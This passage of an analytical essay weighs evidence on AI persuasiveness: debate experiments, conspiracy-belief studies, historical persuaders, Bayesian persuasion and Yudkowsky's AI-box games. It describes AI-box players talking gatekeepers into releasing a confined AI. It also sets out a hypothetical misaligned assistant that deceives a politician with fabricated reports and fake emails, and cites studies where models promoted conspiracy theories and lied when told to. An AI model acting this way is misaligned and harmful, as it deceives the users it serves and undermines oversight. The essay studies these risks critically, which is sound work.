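where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. For example, if the debaters averaged 54 words and a model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, its target for the rest would be 48. The method matches average length, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

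The slowed AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed version. Both versions used the same models and general instructions, so this is strong evidence that writing more, or faster, causes much of AI's advantage. The researchers changed length and delay together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

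Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They used software to extract the claims and check them against the web. AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, a line fitted to the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

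Participants' own ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much, and the AI seemed more human. In 71 per cent of human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on information. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by information, which counts against the idea that the human persuaders simply relied on facts too much.

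An R² of 0.89 is less conclusive than it may seem because it describes 13 group averages rather than thousands of individual people, whose reactions are far harder to predict. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random, so groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways. Three explanations would fit the pattern equally well. Each claim might add a little persuasion, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its items.

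The number of claims cannot fully explain the results. The slowed AI made about 12 per conversation, while the coached debaters, judging by the size of their reported increase, made fewer than five, yet the two sides tied. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or used each one more effectively. The long delays or short messages may also have hurt the AI in ways unrelated to facts.

Confident language is another possible explanation. In the quiz study, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and that this was associated with its success. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked the conversations from their own study, they found that AI used such words less often than the humans did. Confident language may help more in a quiz, where the question is usually which of two answers is right, than in a discussion of policy.

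Accuracy seems to have little to do with persuasiveness. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up. Some of the models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. A persuader that produces many claims quickly can therefore be effective without being right, and participants could not be relied on to notice when it was wrong.

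### Whether human speed is a fair condition

The tie at human speed can be read as showing that the AI was never the better persuader. It needed five times as many words to win, so it may have won simply by saying more. The slowed comparison is also closer to many real situations, such as a telephone call, a meeting or a court hearing. At that pace, the AI showed no sign of understanding something about human minds that no human does, which is what people who fear irresistible persuasion usually imagine.

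The opposite view is that speed is part of the ability. Nobody limits a chess computer to the number of positions a grandmaster can consider when comparing how well they play. An AI can also reply faster than a person in text messages and online chat, so if the question is which would be more persuasive there, slowing the AI removes one of its main advantages.

The slowed AI may also have performed below its potential. The researchers had told it to persuade by providing information, which works best in longer messages, and then limited it to 50 words without looking for the best way to persuade at that length. By then, its opponents had done about 16 hours of paid research and eight hours of coaching on the same issues. Matching world-class debaters under these conditions is impressive, and a model trained to write short, well-chosen messages might do better.

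But the full-speed contest was not neutral either, because the humans worked alone and without prepared text. For practical purposes, a fairer contest would let both sides use whatever they would use in a real campaign.

The full-speed comparison better reflects what happens when a person chats with an AI in text, and there AI has a clear lead. Slowing the AI down is a better test of whether it has found more effective things to say, and so far it has not been shown to. This matters for the larger argument because AI may struggle to extend its lead through speed or volume alone. Writing faster would gain almost nothing, since AI already writes a reply in less than a second and the reader needs more than a minute to read it. Making more claims would probably bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of about 4 points. If each further tripling were worth the same,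 another 4 points would take well over 100 claims in one conversation, and few people would read them all.

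## Exceptional human persuaders and the limits of persuasion

No human persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments stood far above the rest, so people who think that much more is possible tend to argue from history instead. They point to cult leaders, swindlers and demagogues who got others to do things that no ethics committee would let an experimenter attempt. They treat each as an existence proof, an actual case that shows something to be possible. The argument has three premises:

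1. Some people have moved others to extreme acts by persuading them.
2. Those people had ordinary human brains and a limited number of hours in the day.
3. A system without those limits could do more.

People disagree about whether persuasion caused the extreme acts, and whether better brains or more time would have made the great persuaders more persuasive. Hardly anyone disputes that they had ordinary brains and limited time.

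Defenders of the argument often imagine an AI that begins by imitating the best human persuaders and then adds perfect recall, endless patience and time to weigh every sentence. Some also imagine it combining the talents of many persuaders. Even a gifted persuader fails with most people, but nearly everyone may be susceptible to somebody. If 20 persuaders could each win over a different 3 per cent of the population, a system with all their abilities would win over 60 per cent. Defenders add that the most extreme case on record is rarely the limit of what is possible, just as the speed of the fastest horse was not the limit on how fast a person could travel.

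These are reasonable grounds for expecting some headroom, but they depend on being able to copy a persuader's appeal. A woman may follow a preacher because he sat with her family through an illness, and a program that reproduced his sermons word for word would not have done that. Removing a limit also helps only if the limit mattered. More hours would bring a cult leader more followers if he attracts few people because he can't meet enough of them, but would mostly bring more refusals if most people don't want what he offers.

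Extreme cases of persuasion that depend on skill alone are surprisingly hard to find. The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the examples of Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the telephone, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison. Readers replied that surrendering is usually in a surrounded robber's interest, so Voss was helping the men see that. Guzmán had a brother running the business outside and associates who brought in suitcases of cash for bribes.

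*Levels of superpersuasion* makes a similar case about famous leaders. Rasputin had influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, but stronger-willed people at court were unmoved and murdered him. Steve Jobs was known for bending people's sense of reality, but his influence did not extend far beyond selling computers and phones. The essay also suggests that a thousand copies of Chairman Mao would probably not all succeed.

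Luck also makes it hard to infer skill from success. If 10,000 people try to found a movement and each has one chance in a thousand, about ten will succeed even if all are equally skilled, and historians will write about those ten. Repeated success in unrelated settings would be much better evidence of skill, but most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice.

### Jim Jones

Jim Jones founded the Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s, took it to California, and in 1977 moved much of his congregation to Jonestown, a farming settlement in the jungle of Guyana. On 18 November 1978, gunmen from the Temple killed a visiting US congressman, Leo Ryan, and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Jones told his followers to drink poison, and more than 900 people died in Jonestown that day, about a third of them children.

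A good part of what happened at Jonestown was killing, though it may look like the most extreme thing one person has ever talked others into. The children could not consent, and adults gave many of them the poison first. Armed guards surrounded the pavilion where people had gathered. On an audio recording of the meeting, a member named Christine Miller argues for another way out, and the crowd shouts her down. The Peoples Temple had taken people's passports and read their letters, and the nearest town was several miles away.

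Jones's followers were also self-selected. The Temple attracted people who wanted the racial integration, meals and care for the elderly that it offered. Thousands passed through it, and many who disliked the beatings or the demands for money left before the move to Guyana, so the thousand or so people at Jonestown had already gone along with one demand after another. They had often known Jones for years, and he had rehearsed mass suicide with them. He also had authority from outside the Temple, as an ordained minister and through politicians in San Francisco, who courted him for his supporters' votes and labour. The mayor gave him a seat on the city's housing commission.

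Jones clearly had skill, since he built a large following from nothing and kept much of it through hardship. But his career shows skill at gathering receptive people and binding them to him over two decades. Nothing suggests he could have talked a stranger into suicide in an afternoon. Even at Jonestown, more than a dozen residents took the chance to leave with Ryan.

Adults seem hard to convert to religions in general. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption, because adults already hold competing beliefs. The essay still expects AI to have advantages over a cult leader, such as being able to answer when a believer prays to it. An AI could also stay in contact with each follower for years, as Jones did, and with far more followers at once, but it would not have guards or an isolated jungle settlement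 like his unless people provided them.

### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud involved almost no coercion or isolation. For decades, he used some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals, and sent everyone statements showing profits from trades he had never made. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients believed their accounts held about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

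Madoff's victims included banks, charities and professional fund managers, which is strong evidence that fraud doesn't only work on gullible people. But from their point of view, he wasn't persuading them to do anything extreme. They gave money to an adviser who had apparently earned steady returns for years and who paid clients whenever they asked. Given the returns shown on their statements, investing was fairly sensible. The fraud depended much more on false evidence than on an unusual power to change minds.

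Madoff had also earned a reputation elsewhere, by running a large, genuine share-trading business and serving as chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. Many clients came to him through friends or clubs. Others had never met him and invested through funds that passed their money on to him. He sometimes turned people away, which made an account with him seem like a privilege. By the end, satisfied clients were doing most of the persuading, and they believed what they were telling their friends.

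Luck played a large part in how long Madoff's fraud lasted. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, studied Madoff's returns, concluded that they were practically impossible, and repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, from 2000 onwards. He reached that conclusion by checking the numbers, not through any special resistance to charm. The regulator's inspector general reported in 2009 that it had received ample warning and had never carried out a competent investigation. A competent investigation would probably have ended Madoff's career years earlier, leaving him too obscure to serve as an example of exceptional persuasion.

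Madoff's case suggests only that people will act on false evidence when it is hard to check and everyone they trust has already accepted it. An AI could forge account statements more easily than Madoff's staff did, but it would still need a trusted reputation, either its own or someone else's.

### The AI-box games

The nearest thing to a test of persuasive skill alone is a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, devised in 2002. He was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe if confined to a sealed computer where it could only exchange text with its makers. They said they could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat, while the other person played the gatekeeper and tried to keep him in.

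The rules he published after the first two games require the gatekeeper to keep talking for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may use any argument, drop out of character or refuse to be logical, and wins by never agreeing to release the AI. The person playing the AI may lie and invent facts about the imaginary world, so if he claims to have produced a cure for cancer, the cure works within the game. He may not offer real money or make real threats, and he can't win through a trick of wording, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Both players must keep everything except the outcome secret unless they both agree to reveal more.

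Yudkowsky won the first game, in March 2002, against Nathan Russell, who would have received $10 for holding out. He won again that July against David McFadzean, with $20 at stake. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three further games against people who had offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost the next two, for a total of three wins in five games, then stopped, partly because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

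Other people have also won as the AI. A player called Tuxedage lost his first game in that role and won his second. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes that win and another he had as gatekeeper. He then lost two more games as the AI. He wrote that in one of them the players exchanged about 13,000 words over two and a half hours, and that a win would have earned $750 for charity. He later gave his overall record as three wins and three losses. LessWrong's page *AI Boxing (Containment)* also credits Justin Corwin with persuading a gatekeeper, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a more recent player's account of losing.

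These games exclude most of the help that Jones and Madoff had. The players communicated only by text, usually for a few hours, with no guards and no forged accounts. If the reports are honest, and there is no particular reason to think they aren't, some people who were sure that no words could move them were wrong. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, but the gatekeepers' confidence that they could resist two hours of persuasion in a game seems to have been much less justified.

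Selection is still a serious problem. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured confining AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded, so his opponents were interested in the subject and willing to take an imaginary AI seriously for hours. He relaxed this policy for the high-stakes games, and thought those opponents were mainly curious. The one he beat later wrote that he had been indifferent to the money and eager to see the method, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky then lost the next two games, which fits that view, but three games are too few to show it, because a player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game would win at most one of three about a third of the time.

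Nobody knows how many AI-box games people have played. Players are more likely to announce a surprising win by the AI than a game in which the gatekeeper refused for two hours. Tuxedage, who had looked into it, regarded wins by the AI as rare exceptions. The record is so incomplete that he at first believed only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI.

Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell how the AI players won. A gatekeeper might have found an argument about the imaginary AI convincing, or might have accepted a reason from outside the game, for example that a defeat would make people take AI risk more seriously. Accepting an outside reason would not be evidence about whether people would release a real AI. The AI player might also have used emotional pressure or private knowledge about the gatekeeper. A general argument might work on many people, whereas pressure based on one person's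 history would have to be reworked for each new gatekeeper. Yudkowsky says only that he used no clever trick and did it the hard way. He keeps the transcripts secret because he thinks readers would decide that they would never have fallen for it, but secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out whether they would be right. In Tuxedage's winning game, one outsider read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which at least makes an invented result less likely.

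It is also unclear whether a gatekeeper who gives in has been lastingly convinced. When asked afterwards whether the decision still seemed right, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage thought for a while and said that it did not. This suggests a temporary state more than a change of mind, though a brief lapse would be enough for a real AI to escape.

*Levels of superpersuasion* objects that the players knew they were chatting with Yudkowsky and were not guarding anything. It adds that real prisons hold people of human intelligence quite reliably, and inmates rarely talk their way out. A commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic* gives the exception of Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over enough of his guards to contact a terrorist group outside. The low stakes make release easier in the game than in reality, but the limit of a few hours and the merely human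 persuader make it harder. It is hard to say which matters more. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems fair. They are decent evidence that confident people misjudge their own resistance, but a poor guide to how often a determined guard would fail.

### Whether persuasive ability is a stable trait

If great persuaders owe their success to skill, the same people should keep doing best with new audiences. Sales and fundraising are good places to check this because there are thousands of attempts to count, but a short record can be misleading. Suppose 100 equally skilled fundraisers each speak to 40 people a day, and each conversation has a 5 per cent chance of producing a donor. The average fundraiser gets two donors a day, but the luckiest will typically get six. Over 200 working days, the luckiest will finish only about 12 per cent above the average. Someone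 who has twice the average number of donors after a year is therefore either better at the job or working in areas where people are more likely to give.

Research on sales finds stable differences between salespeople, but no single trait that explains them. *Drivers of sales performance* (Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, 2011) combined studies published between 1982 and 2008. Knowledge relevant to selling, the ability to adapt to the customer and general cognitive ability were among the best predictors of performance, but each was only modestly related to it. How well salespeople understood what their job required was related to performance about as strongly. Sales also depend on a person's territory, product and leads, so even a consistent record is not a measure of persuasive skill alone.

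Good salespeople's skill is partly know-how that others can learn. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues randomly paired workers at a sales call centre and had them discuss their methods in structured meetings. Sales rose by more than 20 per cent, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. This supports the existence-proof argument in one way, because an AI can probably learn whatever a colleague can learn in conversation. But it also suggests that much of the gap between average and excellent persuaders is ordinary good practice that a company could teach to everyone.

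Other advantages have little to do with what a persuader says. Landry, Lange and colleagues (2006), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Charity*, sent fundraisers to nearly 5,000 homes. More attractive women raised more money, and a moderate difference in their looks had about as large an effect as offering donors a lottery entry. An experienced fundraiser may owe part of a strong record to such advantages, and would lose them in a text chat.

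In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people within each group differed by only about 0.7 points. The simplest reading is that persuasion leaves little room for skill. Some tasks have a low ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, any careful adult can avoid losing. Sceptics think persuasion may be similar, because audiences are unpredictable and push back against people who want something from them. Unpredictability makes a skill harder to see and slower to learn, but it doesn't set a ceiling. Luck decides most single hands of poker, and good players still win over thousands of them.

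Another reading is that a 14-minute text chat is too short to reveal differences in skill. Much of what makes someone like Jones effective, such as choosing whom to approach and deepening a relationship over years, cannot happen in a single conversation with an assigned stranger. If so, differences between persuaders should widen with longer contact, and the same people should be the most persuasive each time. A study could test both predictions by randomly assigning people to each persuader and keeping them paired for several months, but the existing experiments cannot.

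Either way, the spread among humans is a poor guide to how much better than humans a persuader could be. Elite sprinters finish within a few hundredths of a second of each other, and a car easily beats all of them. A narrow spread shows that people share the same limits, but it is weak evidence about what would happen without those limits. AI outperformed all the human groups, so even the short task left some room for improvement, though the advantage seems to have come mainly from writing faster.

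Evolution is another reason to expect little room for AI to surpass the best human persuaders. Humans have been trying to persuade each other, and to avoid being fooled, for so long that natural selection may already have found most of what works. This argument has some force for face-to-face persuasion between people who know each other, but less for fluent text from a machine, because epistemic vigilance, the everyday checking of speakers and their claims, developed before such text existed.

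### A ceiling for rational listeners

Historical examples don't show how much the most effective possible persuader could achieve, but economists can calculate this exactly for a perfectly rational listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), use the example of a judge who must acquit or convict a defendant. She wants the just verdict and initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose any investigation, including which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

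If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts only the 30 per cent who are guilty. He can win more convictions with a deliberately imperfect investigation that finds every guilty defendant guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent. The results for 100 such defendants are as follows.

| Finding | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
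|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Innocent | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. Each verdict is reasonable given the evidence she sees. When the investigation reports that a defendant is guilty, the chance that the report is correct is 30 out of 60, so she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The model assumes that she then convicts, and the prosecutor could make sure of it by letting the investigation clear slightly more of the innocent.

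No investigation can do better than this. A rational listener's beliefs may go up or down with the evidence, but on average they have to equal her starting belief, because otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would push her and should have moved already. The judge convicts only when she believes guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. If she convicts with probability C, those cases alone contribute at least C × 0.5 to her average belief, which is 0.3. So

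C × 0.5 ≤ 0.3, and therefore C ≤ 0.6.

More generally, the highest possible success rate is the listener's starting belief divided by the certainty she needs before acting. A judge who insisted on 90 per cent certainty would convict at most a third of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.9). Matthew Robertson studies a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. He finds that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion even if her aversion is very strong, provided that the prosecutor does not underestimate it. An investigation designed for a judge who needs 50 per cent certainty would leave a stricter judge no more than 50 per cent certain of guilt, so she would acquit everyone.

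The ceiling also depends on the judge's starting belief being accurate. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* shows that a persuader whose starting beliefs differ from the listener's can gain in situations where he would gain nothing if they agreed. Suppose that 60 of the 100 defendants are guilty and only the prosecutor knows it. The same investigation now gives a finding of guilt for all 60 and for about 17 of the 40 innocent, so the judge, reasoning correctly from a mistaken starting belief, convicts 77.

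A persuader can exceed the ceiling only if the listener makes some kind of error. She may be wrong about where the evidence came from. If the prosecutor secretly arranges for every defendant to receive a finding of guilt, and the judge still believes that only three in seven innocent people receive one, she will convict all 100. This is close to what Madoff did with his account statements. The listener may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a witness is twice as likely to tell a certain story if the defendant is guilty. Hearing it should raise the judge's belief in guilt from 30 to 46 per cent, and she should acquit. If she reads the story in two newspapers and takes them for separate witnesses, her belief rises to 63 per cent and she convicts.

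The model leaves out a good deal of ordinary persuasion. It assumes that the judge's goals stay fixed, while a real persuader may change what someone wants, for instance by arousing sympathy. It also assumes that the judge instantly sees everything that follows from what she knows. Real people don't, so a good argument can change their minds a lot without new evidence, often bringing them closer to the truth. An economist's forum post, *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI and faces the objection that the model requires a list of every possible state of the world. Such a list is easy to write for a verdict but practically impossible for most questions people argue about.

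The ceiling is still useful for judging extreme claims. If a rational gatekeeper thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that releasing an AI would be safe, and wants to be 99 per cent sure before he does it, even a perfect persuader could get him to release it only about once in a hundred attempts. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Either his gatekeepers were much less strict about a game with little at stake, or he found ways to make them err. An AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would have to cause such errors in nearly everybody, including people on guard against it, which neither Jones nor Madoff came close to doing.

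## Tireless adaptive dialogue

An AI might have five advantages over a human in conversation. It can answer each listener's own objection, recall relevant facts immediately, stay patient indefinitely, talk to a great many people at the same time, and return to the same person for weeks or months. Short experiments have tested the first two fairly well, but they provide much less evidence about patience and long contact. Talking to many people at the same time depends mainly on cost.

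### Answering a person's own reasons

Conspiracy theories are a good test of tailored rebuttal, because two people can believe the same theory for different reasons and a standard reply may address neither. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed one. Each described the theory and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the belief into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then received their reasons and rating and argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

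In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 per cent among people who discussed their theory and by 1 per cent in the control group. The difference was 16.8 points on the scale, and in the second experiment it was 12.3. Belief fell less, by about 6 points in the pooled data from both experiments, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. The effect had not measurably shrunk when the researchers contacted the first group again after 10 days and after two months.

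Such durability is unusual but not unique. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgements that lasted at least two weeks. Political attitudes seem to revert faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and the policy effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly gone after five to ten months. One guess is that people who learn their main evidence was wrong have little reason to return to it, whereas they hear new arguments about taxes or benefits every week. However, the conspiracy follow-up stopped at two months.

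### Recalling the relevant facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed the conspiracy dialogue one feature at a time to find out which features mattered. The first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
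| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. The brief version used half as many words and a third fewer factual claims, yet did no worse. In the policy experiments, by contrast, groups that made more claims were more persuasive. Conspiracy believers may need only the few facts that answer their own reasons. But the brief version had just 137 participants and could have been somewhat weaker without the researchers noticing.

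A second experiment, with 903 people, replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. Compared with an unrelated chat, the full dialogue lowered belief by about 13 points and the single message by about 10. The single message had roughly 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58 per cent to all of it. Most of the benefit came from the first reply, but the model already had each participant's reasons in writing, which a persuader usually has to discover by talking. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static AI-written message.

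An AI has less information to draw on just after a major event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. People who suspected a conspiracy discussed their theory with an AI, read a list of the known facts, or chatted about something else. In both experiments, discussing the theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat and about 6 points more than the list.

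Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives, so the AI argued from facts less than it had with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions or pointed people to credible sources. The effect was about half the size of the one in 2024, which is consistent with the idea that facts account for much of the persuasion. But the conversation still outperformed the list, which suggests that conversation adds something even when facts are scarce, if only by holding people's attention for longer.

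### Patience and parallel conversations

Little evidence suggests that patience or warmth produced these results. *Just the Facts* found that larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. However, an eight-minute conversation does little to test patience. A human might get irritated when a relative keeps raising the same claim, and an AI's patience would be more useful there than in these experiments.

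An AI that can hold many conversations at once lets an organisation talk to huge numbers of people without a large staff, though it does not make any single conversation more persuasive. A million conversations of 8.4 minutes each would take one person about 140,000 hours, or 70 years of full-time work. An AI company with enough computers could hold them all in a day. It could also change what the AI argues for everywhere at once, whereas a campaign with a thousand canvassers has to persuade the canvassers first, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist.

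### Talking people into conspiracy theories

An AI that can find the right facts for each listener can also invent them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard version of GPT-4o, which had similar effects and almost never refused.

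The averages don't show that large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The AI led many people to think a theory might have some truth to it, and convinced a smaller number more firmly that it had none.

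Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting theories to 4.6 points, while its success at debunking them stayed at about 11. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really try, and often argued against the theory. When it complied, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

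Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The problem therefore depends on more than people's susceptibility, because developers can also make a model much less likely to exploit it.

The results do not show that AI could convert firm sceptics, because these participants were undecided, or that the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected the AI's claims straight afterwards. In the first experiment, the correction left people believing the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. In the last experiment, people also wrote social media posts and said how likely they were to share them. They were much less willing to spread a new suspicion than to hold one. Promoting a theory raised the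 share willing to post in favour of it by at most 9 percentage points, while debunking cut that share by 24.

### The trusted adviser

In those experiments, the AI had a few minutes to make its case. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an assistant with a long record of good advice could persuade someone without winning any single debate. In its example, an AI wants to turn a politician against a longtime adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says the adviser is secretly working against the politician. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot. The AI fabricates a think-tank report that finds the adviser's past advice poor, and constituents' emails, some of them fake, demand action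 on an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

According to this argument, people usually benefit from believing a reliable assistant, because checking takes time and those who check everything fall behind rivals who don't. The assistant also decides what its user reads, so the user may never see contrary evidence, or may see only an unfair summary of it. A false claim then looks like all the surprising claims that turned out to be true, and it appears to have independent support. A user who counts that support as separate evidence makes the same mistake as someone who reads one witness's story in two newspapers and counts it twice.

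Suppose an assistant makes 200 surprising claims a year, 199 of them true, and each takes an hour to check. Checking them all would take five weeks of full-time work and catch one falsehood, so it is reasonable not to bother. But the politician could check only the few high-stakes claims, and an accusation that might end a colleague's career is surely one of them. The argument is more convincing for many small nudges, none of which is worth an hour of checking.

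The essay's fairly limited conclusion is that such an AI would probably get most people to do something slightly crazy, but not to believe that one plus one is three.

Even this depends on the strong assumption that the politician gets most information through the AI, directly or through staff who use it, and has largely stopped checking what it says. The essay supports this by citing the rapid adoption of AI in government, including the Pentagon's plans to put leading models on all its networks. But adoption doesn't prove dependence, since a minister can use AI to summarise bills every day and still learn what colleagues are like by working with them.

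The argument also requires second opinions to be missing or ineffective. The essay assumes that the AI is trying to deceive, that other AI systems cooperate with it, and that nobody has introduced safeguards. It accepts that a rival AI might expose the lie, but doubts that one would necessarily be willing or able to. Even if one did, the politician might treat the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. These are real possibilities, but the accused adviser would have strong reason to defend himself, and politicians have opponents and journalists looking for their errors. A lack of effective second opinions is more plausible for private decisions, such as whether to leave a job, because no one else may know what the AI advised.

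A shopping experiment somewhat supports the idea that people follow an assistant when they have little reason to resist. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.1 per cent of people who talked to a persuasive AI chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. Labelling the books as sponsored reduced the figure only to 55.5 per cent. However, choosing the wrong book does little harm, and the participants had no long history with the assistant.

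### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Altman later worried about a model that convinces people of things without anyone intending it, unlike the politician's AI, which deceives on purpose. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in conversations that began with ordinary requests for information or advice. They used 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations to simulate 6,000 conversations with five models. Another language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. For comparison, they had the models try to persuade in some of the conversations.

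Without being told to persuade, the models used at least one of 40 persuasive techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63.4 per cent used at least one. The models mostly appealed to logic, in 69 per cent of replies, compared with 23 per cent for humans. On mental health, they turned to encouragement, using it in 53 per cent of replies. People used more personal testimony and more appeals to negative emotions.

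The near-universal figure is less alarming than it sounds, because giving a reason and encouraging someone both count as techniques, and an assistant could hardly give helpful advice without using one. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message is persuasive. The users were also simulated, so they had no real beliefs to change.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) provides better evidence of an actual effect. In this experiment with spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted relative to a control group even when the AI had no explicit instruction to persuade, and the direction and size of the shift depended on the stance the AI took. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that further training on examples of persuasion about harmless topics can make a model more likely to persuade people, unprompted, on controversial and harmful ones.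 A company that trained an assistant to sell holidays might therefore unintentionally get one that also pushes its users on politics.

### Whether repeated contact adds up

If an AI's influence grew with every conversation, a modest effect could become very large. Suppose one conversation shifts someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift remains a month later, roughly as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. If the AI repeats the conversation monthly and it always works equally well, the total shift approaches

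immediate effect ÷ (1 − share retained) = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

Weekly conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade. If 60 per cent of it fades each month at a steady rate, about 81 per cent remains after a week, and the total would approach 53 points, enough to turn many opponents into supporters. But this compounding depends on how quickly people tire of a persuader. If each conversation were a fifth less effective than the one before, because the arguments had become familiar, the total would peak at about 21 points in the fifth week and then decline.

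People may tire of talking to a persuasive AI quite fast. In the quiz study, Claude's influence declined with each question, and Gausen reported that people enjoyed AI companionship less over time even as they sought more of it. Across the four experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Experience may have made them warier, or they may have been different to begin with. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, so an assistant that earned trust over time could become more persuasive even as its user became more experienced. People might also consult a useful assistant every day for years, even if a campaigner would soon bore them.

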